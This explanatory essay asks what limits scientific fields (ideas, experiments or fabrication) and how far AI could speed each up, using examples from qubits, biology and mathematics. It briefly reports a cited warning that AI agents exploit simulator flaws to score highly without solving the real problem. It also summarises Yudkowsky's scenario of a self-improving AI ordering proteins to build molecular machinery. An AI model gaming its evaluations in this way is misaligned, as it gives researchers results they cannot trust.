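# What limits a research field: ideas, experiments or fabrication, and how much AI can speed it up

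## Ideas, experiments and fabrication: the three things that can limit research

Scientific research needs ideas, experiments, and specimens and devices to experiment with. Artificial intelligence (AI) is quickly reducing the time and effort that ideas and analysis take. It does much less, directly, to make a crystal grow faster or a patient recover sooner. How much AI will speed up a field therefore depends on what limits that field, so a forecaster has to start by asking how much faster the field would move if thinking took almost no time or effort.

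In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would limit research if machines outdid people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer. He answers that experiments, observations and well-supported conclusions would stay scarce. How much AI could speed up research varies widely between fields. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 90% of what slows pure mathematics but only 30% of what slows commercial aviation. He calculates a speedup (the factor by which the time to a stated result shrinks) of about 10 for mathematics and 1.4 for aviation. The percentages are guesses for the sake of argument, but they differ so much that a single figure for all of science would mean little.

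### One pass through the loop

Most laboratory research follows a loop. Researchers propose something to try, make it, measure it and analyse the result, then use the analysis to decide what to try next. A pass through the loop counts as a round if the researchers need its result before they can plan the next one.

Superconducting qubits are a convenient example. They are tiny circuits on a chip that can hold a quantum state when cooled to a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. The state decays, and its typical survival time, called the lifetime, limits how accurately any computer built from these circuits can work. Bland, Bahrami and colleagues (2025) at Princeton University set out to lengthen the lifetime of a standard design, the transmon, in *2D transmons with lifetimes and coherence times exceeding 1 millisecond*.

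Earlier measurements on tantalum circuits had traced the energy losses in roughly equal parts to the surfaces of the circuit and to the sapphire underneath. The sapphire limited the quality factor (lifetime multiplied by angular frequency) to about 7.7 million, so the group proposed putting the tantalum on high-resistivity silicon instead. To make the chips, the group stripped the natural oxide off the silicon, deposited tantalum at 600 to 650 °C in ultra-high vacuum, etched the pattern, and added the Josephson junction, a layer of aluminium oxide between two layers of aluminium that turns a resonant circuit into a qubit. The group then measured 45 qubits on nine chips for over three days, because lifetimes fluctuate by a sizeable fraction of their average. The longest lifetime measured was 1.68 milliseconds, and the mean over all 45 qubits was 0.45 milliseconds.

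Once the loss in the sapphire was gone, it became clear that many of the qubits lost the phase of their quantum state sooner than they lost its energy, which suggested a problem in the junction. Bland and colleagues then made junctions in a cleaner vacuum chamber, and the coherence time (how long the phase survives) rose from about 0.45 times the energy lifetime to about 1.2 times. They attributed much of the remaining trouble to stray photons in the readout circuit and to oxide on the tantalum. *A Review of Design Concerns in Superconducting Quantum Circuits* (2024) describes the same cycle for designers, who correct the simulation or the fabrication and repeat the process when measurements differ too much from the simulation.

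Different steps of the loop can set its pace. A field is insight-limited if better ideas, analysis or choice of trials would speed progress most. The Princeton group moved to silicon because it knew where the loss was. Without that knowledge, a group could have tried many metals and surface treatments on sapphire first. A field is experiment-limited if the number, length or quality of physical trials and measurements sets the pace. For example, a group with many finished chips but only one refrigerator to test them in would be limited by experiments.

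A field is fabrication-limited if making the specimen, device or product takes most of the time or money. A superconducting chip with four layers of niobium typically takes six weeks to make, according to Seeqc's *Foundry Services*. *The Future of Quantum Computing with Superconducting Qubits* (2022) gives a build time of months for advanced quantum processors, which need dozens of lithography steps. In *I Spent a Decade Waiting on Quantum Wafers*, Bhaskar recalls waits of more than six months for trapped-ion chips in 2025, though he now runs a foundry's quantum business and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

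Some research has no physical step, so it doesn't have to wait for fabrication. DeBardeleben follows a public table of record-holding graphs, with 126 entries, where a computer can both generate a candidate and check it. The table's log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the entries. The log is incomplete and is not proof that AI caused the burst.

Some writers divide the limits further. Duraisamy counts capital and regulation separately, and DeBardeleben adds the choices that institutions make. These further limits can cause long delays. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. The delays mostly occur outside the loop, between a design and permission to try it, or between a result and its use.

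### The binding constraint, and why it moves

The binding constraint is the input that would speed progress most if there were more of it, given the present supply of the others. Refrigerators show why the supply of the other inputs matters. Before anyone can measure a superconducting qubit, the chip has to cool to within about a tenth of a degree of absolute zero. Geffroy, Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *An ultracompact dilution refrigerator for fast quantum device characterization*, call thermal cycling, the cooling and rewarming of chips, a central bottleneck in developing such devices. A conventional refrigerator with full wiring needs about 48 hours, and a faster type that loads samples from below needs about 7 hours. Their own machine, which weighs 3 kg and measures 10 cm across, needs 2.1 hours to cool a chip and warm it up again.

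Faster cooling matters most to a laboratory with many chips to test. A single wafer from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *SQUILL Foundry* can carry up to 110 different designs. Testing all of them one at a time would take 220 days of cooling in a conventional refrigerator and under ten days in the small one, although a conventional machine can hold several chips at once, which narrows the gap. Cooling is the main limit for a group with a full wafer. A group that waits six weeks for its foundry to make a single chip would save only two days.

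The small machine also sacrifices some measurement quality. It cools to 70 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, while a conventional one reaches about 10 thousandths. The test qubits inside it had lifetimes of only about two millionths of a second, which Geffroy and colleagues attribute to the temperature. They recommend the machine for screening many devices. In its present form, it would have been of little use for the Princeton question, which concerned lifetimes hundreds of times longer.

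Once the binding constraint eases, another takes its place. The group with 110 designs gets through them in ten days and then waits for the next wafer, so fabrication is now the limit. Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate the same shift for a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological processes that nothing can speed up. If AI speeds up the mental work 100-fold and the rest of the laboratory work 25-fold, the project takes 3.6 months. The biological processes then take up 83% of the time, up from 8%, and speeding up the mental work further could save at most about a week.

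The constraint can also differ between stages of work in one field, so anyone applying diagnostic tests has to specify the stage. According to the 2022 paper on superconducting processors, manufacturing takes longer as the processors grow more sophisticated, and many faults stay hidden until the finished processor is cold, when it is too late to adjust a later step in the process. A field can therefore be limited by a lack of good designs at first and by fabrication later. DeBardeleben imagines a materials search in which AI agents generate 10,000 compositions, simulations cut them to 40, the programme picks six for synthesis, and the instrument schedule has room for two. More computing would produce more candidates, but the instrument schedule would still have room for only two samples.

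### Throughput and latency

Throughput is how many trials run per month, and latency is how long one trial takes from start to result. A second conventional refrigerator doubles the number of chips a group can cool in a month, but each chip still takes 48 hours. If the group has ten independent designs and each refrigerator cools one chip at a time, one refrigerator takes twenty days to get through them and ten take two days. If each design depends on the result of the one before, ten refrigerators also take twenty days, because only one can be used at a time.

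Larger wafers add capacity, as extra refrigerators do, but they don't by themselves shorten a production run. MIT Lincoln Laboratory fit twenty times as many chips on each wafer by moving from 50 mm to 200 mm wafers.

Reported speedups often don't separate the number of experiments completed from the time each one takes. Hebenstreit and colleagues list a chemistry robot that handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, each experiment would take an estimated half a day, so the gain was about 40-fold. If the robot ran full batches back to back, each batch took around four and a half hours, roughly as long as one experiment by hand. In that case, nearly all of the gain came from running 16 samples at once, day and night, and a chemist who needed one result before choosing the next experiment would have got it hardly any sooner.

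### Rounds and the time each one takes

Because each round has to wait for the one before, a simple identity holds:

time to a result = number of rounds × time per round

Trials that run side by side belong to the same round. Lower latency shortens each round. Higher throughput helps less directly, since a group that tests more designs at once may need fewer rounds to reach its goal.

AI can act on either factor. It can shorten a round by speeding up calibration, the work of finding the right control settings for every qubit on a new chip. In *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent driven by a language model did this job on a chip with 112 qubits. It calibrated 108 of them in 4.7 hours, including some recabling by hand. By the paper's estimate, an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the whole chip. On a subset of 16 qubits that both calibrated, the agent took 0.6 hours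 and the expert took 3.8. Unlike the expert, the agent did not tune each qubit to its most stable operating point, so it recorded shorter coherence times. The saving of 13 to 20 hours per chip is less than 2% of a round that includes six weeks in a foundry, but it matters more to a laboratory that repeatedly recalibrates the same processor.

Choosing experiments better reduces the number of rounds needed. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm picks each experiment and a robot carries it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected measurements of these laboratories' "acceleration factor", which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6. If trials run one after another, the laboratory needs a sixth as many rounds, and for every trial it skips, it avoids the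 work of making and measuring as well as the thinking.

The figure is probably too favorable to the algorithms. They are usually compared with random sampling, which few competent chemists would use, and most of the comparisons use tables of past results instead of new experiments. A laboratory that works in batches will also save fewer rounds of experiments than individual trials.

### Amdahl's law

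The commonest way to turn a diagnosis into a number comes from computing. Let f be the share of the total time that AI can speed up, and S the factor by which it does so. If the old time is 1, the untouched part still takes 1 − f and the accelerated part now takes f/S. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1/(1 − f + f/S)

In a made-up example, a device needs ten rounds of work, each with six weeks of making and measuring and four weeks of design and analysis. The project takes 100 weeks, and f is 40%. If AI makes design and analysis instantaneous, S is infinite and f/S is zero, so the speedup is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the project takes 60 weeks. If S is only 10, the speedup is still 1.56, which is most of the possible gain.

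The argument goes back to Amdahl (1967), who doubted that connecting many processors was worthwhile. About 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs were "housekeeping" that had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so he put the maximum speed at five to seven times that of a single processor.

In some real research, f is close to 40%. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 doctoral students in computer systems, who spent 21.5% of their effort on designing algorithms and 20.1% on evaluating them. The paper's method automates these two stages, which allows a speedup of at most 1.7, even though the field has no fabrication delays. This limit depends on which stages AI can handle. If AI also took over half of the remaining effort, the limit would rise to 3.4.

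Some of the thinking may also fall outside f. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes the slow, sequential step as human judgement on decisions too new for an AI system to anticipate what the person wants. Its model leaves out physical delays, which Liang treats as an addition to the human effort.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. Liang cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people with more computing power tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory with free analysis might likewise pursue more questions at once, increasing its output without getting any single answer earlier. Economic models of research generalise the law differently, by letting a plentiful input replace part of a scarce one.

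The formula's most serious omission for forecasts of research is that it holds the number of rounds fixed. It counts the time saved by shortening the four weeks of thinking in each round, but not the time saved if better thinking means the group has to make fewer chips. If better choices halved the number of ten-week rounds, the project would take 50 weeks, less than the 60 that Amdahl's law gives for instantaneous thought. If thinking were also instantaneous, the project would take 30 weeks, a speedup of 3.3, even though every chip would still need six weeks of making and measuring.

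## The view that better thinking would speed most research

In the chip example, halving the number of rounds saved more time than making thought instantaneous. People who expect AI to greatly speed up most sciences are counting on it to reduce the number of rounds. They accept that a cell culture grows at its own pace, but they think a better thinker would need far fewer cultures.

### Returns on intelligence

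An early form of the argument concerns AI itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what happens when an AI system uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He compares the process to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. Yudkowsky calls the equivalent number for AI the return on cognitive reinvestment.

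Yudkowsky sets out three positions on how large that return is. On the most pessimistic position, most search problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain, so w units of work bring a return of only log(w). A million units of work then return about 14, and adding those 14 units to the next million raises the next return by about a millionth. On the middle position, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, as one more source of research among many. On the most optimistic position, an AI system improves itself faster and faster. The argument for this is that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in ability apparently did not require exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky admits that this version of the argument is very oversimplified.

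The reactor also shows how much delays matter. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction needed them to keep growing, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same return, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's fast scenario likewise depends on an AI system that can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories. The system then orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours, and builds molecular machinery from them. At three days per round, ten rounds take a month and a thousand take more than eight years, so the scenario is fast only if the system gets nearly everything right within a few attempts.

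Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks a similar question about biology and medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much a field would gain from more intelligence, given everything else it needs. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. His answer assumes millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory work through a computer.

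Amodei lists five factors that would limit even such a system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
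- **Constraints from humans.** These include the law, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** A chip, for example, can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

He expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time, as it finds ways around some of them. He forecasts that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speedup.

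The forecast rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at ten times the present rate. As evidence, he points out that the same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that small projects with little funding have often succeeded. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

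This evidence is suggestive but weak. Scientists who make one major discovery also get better laboratories and more money, which makes a second discovery easier. Biologists needed some of the 25 years before CRISPR editing for experiments, and did not show until 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses. Amodei trained as a biologist, but he also runs a company that sells AI.

He doesn't expect a 100-fold speedup, because some experiments depend on earlier ones and each takes a certain amount of time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These opinions are consistent if AI can raise throughput enormously but research still needs a minimum number of successive rounds of experiments, each of which takes time.

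By 2026 people were making this argument about existing AI systems rather than hypothetical ones. Smith (2026), an economics writer, argues in *A golden age of science is coming* that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers. Smith cites an estimate that the expansion of American research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%, because the most able people had gone into research first. AI agents don't have this problem, since anyone with enough chips can run more copies of the best one. They also don't need decades of training to reach the frontier of a field.

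Smith leaves open whether a huge number of agents can solve a single problem much faster. He is more confident that they can work on many questions in parallel, which would again increase throughput. He calls the medical results so far minor and preliminary. None of this refutes the writer Kevin Kelly's older objection that thinking can't replace experiments, but thinking could save a great deal of time by replacing only some of them.

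### How ideas save experiments

The simplest way to save time is to choose better experiments. Suppose that one candidate drug in 1,000 works and that the tests are independent. The expected number of tests per success is 1 divided by the hit rate (the share of tested candidates that meet the goal), so a laboratory needs 1,000 tests on average. If better reasoning raises the hit rate to 1 in 10, the laboratory needs only 10. At one test a day, the average wait falls from about two years and nine months to ten days.

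A laboratory that can test 1,000 candidates at once saves much less time. At the lower hit rate, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one success, so the laboratory needs about 1.6 batches on average, compared with one at the higher hit rate. The higher hit rate still saves the cost of making and testing 990 candidates, which matters a lot if they are expensive.

Actual improvements in hit rate can also be far smaller than a factor of 100. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which the company's Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 worked. Hit rates ranged from 23% to 35% depending on the model and set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in typical campaigns. Each success therefore took about three or four designs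 instead of seven to ten, although most of the targets were well studied. Antibody design, which started from much lower hit rates, has more room to improve. Laboratory testing still takes weeks in either case.

Researchers can also learn more from data they already have. As an extreme test of this ability, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed seeing whether an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Existing data can't settle a question if nobody has made the measurement needed to decide it, as in Amodei's example from particle physics. Further analysis helps most where instruments collect data faster than people can read it. Databases of genetic sequences, for instance, double in size every four years, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues).

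Simulation can replace some trials. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did far better than decades of careful physical modelling, and a researcher who trusts its prediction may not need to determine the structure in a laboratory. Amodei hopes that better simulations and better animal and cell models will reduce the number of attempts needed in clinical trials. But DeBardeleben points out that establishing where a simulation can be trusted takes measurements. Real data therefore becomes more valuable as researchers simulate more.

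Better instruments make each experiment faster or more informative. The gains range from modest, as with the small refrigerator for screening qubits, to large, as with genome sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Amodei emphasizes this route most because a new instrument speeds up everyone's later work. But somebody has to build and debug the instrument first, which also takes rounds of physical testing.

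### Mathematics and algorithms in 2026

AI produced many new results in mathematics and computer science in 2026. These fields suit it well because a computer can often both propose an answer and check it. For example, a burst of new records in the table of graphs described earlier coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search systems. The table covers the degree–diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps. A computer can check a proposed network exactly by counting the links and steps.

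In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. A 91% failure rate would ruin a drug company that had to pay for a clinical trial with each attempt. A failed attempt at a proof uses only some computing time, so OpenAI could try all the problems.

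In the same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a set of true-or-false conditions, each with three terms, can all hold at once. It said that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it. A computer had checked the AI's proof in the formal language Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The result concerns how running time grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't by itself give engineers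 a faster program.

These results show that the supply of good ideas limited at least parts of mathematics, since the problems had been open for years and nobody needed new equipment or data to solve them. However, a new limit is already appearing, because mathematicians still have to work out what a proof means and what to do with it, even when Lean has confirmed that it is correct. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which the company asked outside experts to organise and understand.

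In this work, unlike in most laboratory science, almost nothing is lost when a candidate fails, and the result of each check can guide the next attempt within seconds. Anthropic observes that most AI discoveries in the months before August 2026 came in areas where checking is relatively fast. Good ideas in biology from the same months may still be waiting to be tested, so this pattern doesn't prove that AI has worse ideas in that field.

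### Co-Scientist and two biology laboratories

Google has tested AI-generated ideas against laboratory results with Co-Scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The best-known case involves José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose group wanted to know how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs get from one species of bacteria to another. These pieces occur in many species and can help to spread antibiotic resistance.

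According to *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), the researchers put this question to the system in 2024, before they had published their answer, and it returned five hypotheses within two days. The top-ranked one matched the group's finding that cf-PICIs pick up tails from different viruses and use them to enter new hosts. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Penadés at first suspected the system had got into his computer, and that Google assured him it hadn't.

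The system could nevertheless have read an important part of the answer in a 2023 paper by Penadés and his colleagues. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* established that these pieces of DNA make their own shells but take their tails from viruses. New Scientist drew attention to the paper in 2025. The remaining step was to propose that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species. That step was still useful, and seeing it required reading the literature well.

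The dispute matters because people often compare the system's two days with the group's ten years. Those ten years included the experiments that showed the final hypothesis to be correct, as well as those behind the 2023 paper, without which the system would have had much less to work with. According to Google DeepMind's account, having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. This is plausible if the team spent years on wrong explanations, but they would still have had to test the right one. The comparison also covers only one question, which was chosen because the researchers already knew the answer.

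In the other case, researchers tested Co-Scientist's proposals in new experiments. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and encouraged the cells to regenerate.

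Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five worked and success had nothing to do with who picked them, both would be among the system's three picks 30% of the time. The comparison also involves only one expert. Penadés and Peltz both co-wrote the Co-Scientist paper, and most of their co-authors worked at Google.

The laboratory work was unusually light because the drugs already existed and nobody had to work out how to make them. The researchers tested them on liver organoids, which are small clusters of human cells that imitate the organ. A doctor would need much more evidence before giving one of the drugs to patients with fibrosis, and gathering that evidence takes up most of the time in drug development. Co-Scientist may have saved Peltz some failed tests at the start of that process. Google DeepMind itself concludes that "the lab sets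 the pace" for much of science, and that agents have made ideas easy to produce but have not made them easy to test.

### Anthropic's search for new enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. The company's AI agents had found an unfamiliar set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. One of the genes encodes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and sits next to a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, so the system might eventually lead to a new tool for biotechnology.

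The discovery itself came from existing data. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions without human input. They found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 possible partner families and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent came across the repeats while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

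Anthropic's scientists then ran new laboratory experiments, which showed that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They also used other researchers' published measurements of an infected *Staphylococcus* culture, in which these RNAs made up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

In Anthropic's paper on the search, Yoon and colleagues explain why this kind of work suits AI. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features specified in advance, so it misses anything unexpected. Human experts can notice oddities but can't read billions of sequences. Analysis was the bottleneck at this stage of the work, and the agents eased it.

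Some biologists doubt that this was the important stage. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* points out that the enzyme was already known and only the pattern around it was new. It also cites a biologist who wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part.

As with Penadés, there is also a dispute about whether the AI made the finding independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a researcher at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its work with Claude and that the new finding matched that work. If Claude had learned of the pattern from his team, the search would be weaker evidence that AI can discover such patterns unaided.

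Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that CRISPR, too, began as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. The new system is at roughly the stage CRISPR had reached in the 1980s. Its discoverers have found a strange pattern and a few short RNAs, but they don't know what the system does and will need further laboratory experiments to find out.

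## The view that the physical world sets the pace

The discoverers of the new enzyme system now have to wait for laboratory experiments. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2008 that even a very intelligent AI system would face similar delays. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he attacked the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone.

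Kelly was arguing against a scenario much like Yudkowsky's, in which a new AI system orders custom proteins and has the beginnings of nanotechnology within days. He expected little to happen on the day after such a system appeared. Reading every paper on cells would not reveal how they age, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run as fast as the computer allows, but researchers have to check it against a real cell, whose metabolism they can't speed up.

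In the same essay, Kelly conceded that smarter-than-human AI might well arrive before 2045, and he had no doubt that it could speed up science. He hoped for a significant rise in the rate of discovery. He denied only that the discoveries would come at once, and he didn't estimate how much faster they might come.

### How much of Kelly's claim survives

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, starts with things people could have worked out much sooner. The Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight took place in 1783. A cleverer thinker may also need less data, just as many people can recognise Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels. These examples benefit from hindsight, since they leave out the ideas that looked just as good but failed when somebody tried them.

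The reply then lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and choose better ones. For running many at once, it describes a robot that tests 1,536 compounds at a time. This raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency, because the cells still grow at their usual rate. Using smaller samples saves material, and in physics it can also save time, but it doesn't make cells divide sooner. To run cell experiments faster, the reply suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Researchers would have to compare such a network with real cells before trusting it, and *Think Twice* accepts that models need physical verification.

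The most serious challenge to Kelly's argument is that better choices of experiment might reduce the number needed. He gave good reasons to think that each experiment takes time, but he only asserted that curing ageing would need "many generations" of them. Suppose that one study of ageing in mice takes three years and the work needs eight in a row, for a total of 24 years. If an AI system chose so well that two studies were enough, the work would take six years, a fourfold speedup, even though each study would still take three years. *Think Twice* suggests that ten experiments might replace a thousand, but it gives no evidence for that ratio.

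Kelly's claim therefore holds as a minimum time, which is the fewest rounds anyone could manage multiplied by the shortest time each can take. This rules out a cure for ageing within a week of a superhuman AI system's arrival. It doesn't rule out Amodei's tenfold speedup, because most fields work far more slowly than the minimum. *Think Twice* points to the Second World War, when governments used money, people and urgency to bring jet aircraft, ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons into use within six years. However, most of the money for the American atomic bomb went on plants to make uranium and plutonium, so the example is as much about fabrication as about thinking.

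### What stays scarce when thinking is cheap

Kelly was arguing with people who expected miracles. DeBardeleben, by contrast, grants that machines may come to outdo them at almost all scientific thinking. He calls the result the scarcity inversion: another hypothesis or analysis becomes cheap compared with the experiment needed to test it. He expects four things to stay scarce:

- **Selection**, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention.
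- **Physical access** to experiments, measurements and observations.
- **Validation**, or establishing which claims the evidence supports.
- **Institutional choice**, or deciding whether to act on those claims, and who answers for the decision.

DeBardeleben raises an objection to his own argument, which is that choosing experiments and weighing evidence are forms of reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. He answers that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or an institution's authorization for a risky experiment.

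This is a good answer for physical access and institutional choice, but it greatly weakens the case for selection and validation. If agents learn to choose experiments well, selection will no longer be scarce, and validation will take about as long as the measurements it requires.

Agents do not yet choose well. DeBardeleben cites a test of methods for ranking hypotheses in which even the better method was far from reliable. He also describes a system, built by Pal and colleagues, that added ideas to a network of concepts for up to 2,000 iterations. After a few hundred, the new concepts stopped taking it further from its starting point, although it still found links between existing ones. DeBardeleben suggests that a fresh start or a physical test may then be more useful than another iteration. He works for a national laboratory, whose instruments would become more valuable if he is right.

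Google DeepMind, which makes AI systems, reaches a similar conclusion in *Conjecture Machines*. The title refers to the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as a series of conjectures and refutations. The company argues that refutations remain slow and costly because they require physical work and institutions. It has set up a laboratory in the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and pays independent scientists to test ideas they developed with AI agents.

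Most scientists have no shortage of ideas, as Google DeepMind also observes, but many of those ideas are wrong. Peltz proposed two drugs for treating liver fibrosis, and neither worked. Good ideas are more valuable when tests are scarce, because each bad idea uses up a test. A laboratory with a long queue of untested hypotheses could therefore be limited by its capacity to run experiments or by its insight into which hypotheses to test first.

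### Why reasoning can't replace the experiment

An AI system often can't test its ideas on old records, even though researchers already hold huge amounts of data. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Records show what happened under past conditions, and a correlation in them may not be causal. For example, hospital records might show that patients who took a certain drug lived longer, but only because doctors had mostly given it to healthier people. A good analyst can correct for recorded differences between patients, but usually not for unrecorded ones. A trial that assigns the drug at random avoids the problem. Tomašev and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, recommend using old data to shorten the list of hypotheses before testing the rest.

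A single experiment may not settle the matter either. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. If a drug has no effect on cells in a dish, the idea may be wrong, but the dose may also have been too low or the cells unsuitable. The researchers then need another experiment to find out which.

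Biology experiments can involve very long waits. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), Blekhman gives the example of mice, which researchers may have to breed for many months to get the right genes. For some diseases, they then have to wait for the mice to grow old before they can measure anything useful.

Other experiments have to wait for a facility or for volunteers. Colliders and neutrino detectors take years to build, and many groups compete to use them. Clinical trials need willing patients, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that better medicine could make them harder to recruit. If 10,000 patients a year were willing to join trials for some disease, a trial that needed 1,000 would take about five weeks to recruit them. If AI divided the disease into 20 equally common types, each with its own drug, recruiting 1,000 patients for each type would take two years. But a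 drug aimed at the right patients may work better, and a larger effect can be detected with fewer patients. If the effect were twice as large, about 250 patients would be enough, and recruiting them would take six months.

Drug development also shows that finding candidates more cheaply doesn't guarantee cheaper results. Computational design and rapid screening have improved greatly, but the inflation-adjusted cost of each approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, according to research that Tomašev and colleagues cite. They name clinical trials as a major cause. But estimates of this cost normally include money spent on drugs that failed, so better predictions of which drugs will work would lower it even if trials stayed just as expensive.

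Researchers can use simulations and cheap laboratory assays as stand-ins for the real test, but how much these help depends on their errors. Suppose ten of 10,000 compositions would work. A simulation that passes all ten, and wrongly passes 1% of the others, leaves about 110 candidates, of which one in 11 is good. If AI agents propose ten times as many compositions of the same quality, the simulation passes about 1,100 and the hit rate is still one in 11. Cutting the simulation's error rate to 0.1% would help far more, leaving about 20 of the original 10,000, half of them good. To improve the simulation that much, researchers would probably need new measurements that show where it goes wrong.

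AI agents can make these errors worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are very good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score highly without solving the real problem. The top-scoring designs therefore most need a physical test.

### Making the specimen and measuring it

In DeBardeleben's hypothetical materials search, the programme makes six compositions but has instrument time for only two. More instrument time would let it measure the other four, but it wouldn't produce a seventh sample. If a superconducting chip takes six weeks to make and two days to cool, fabrication is the main delay, and more measuring equipment would mostly stand idle. A laboratory that speeds up only making or only measuring still has to wait for the other.

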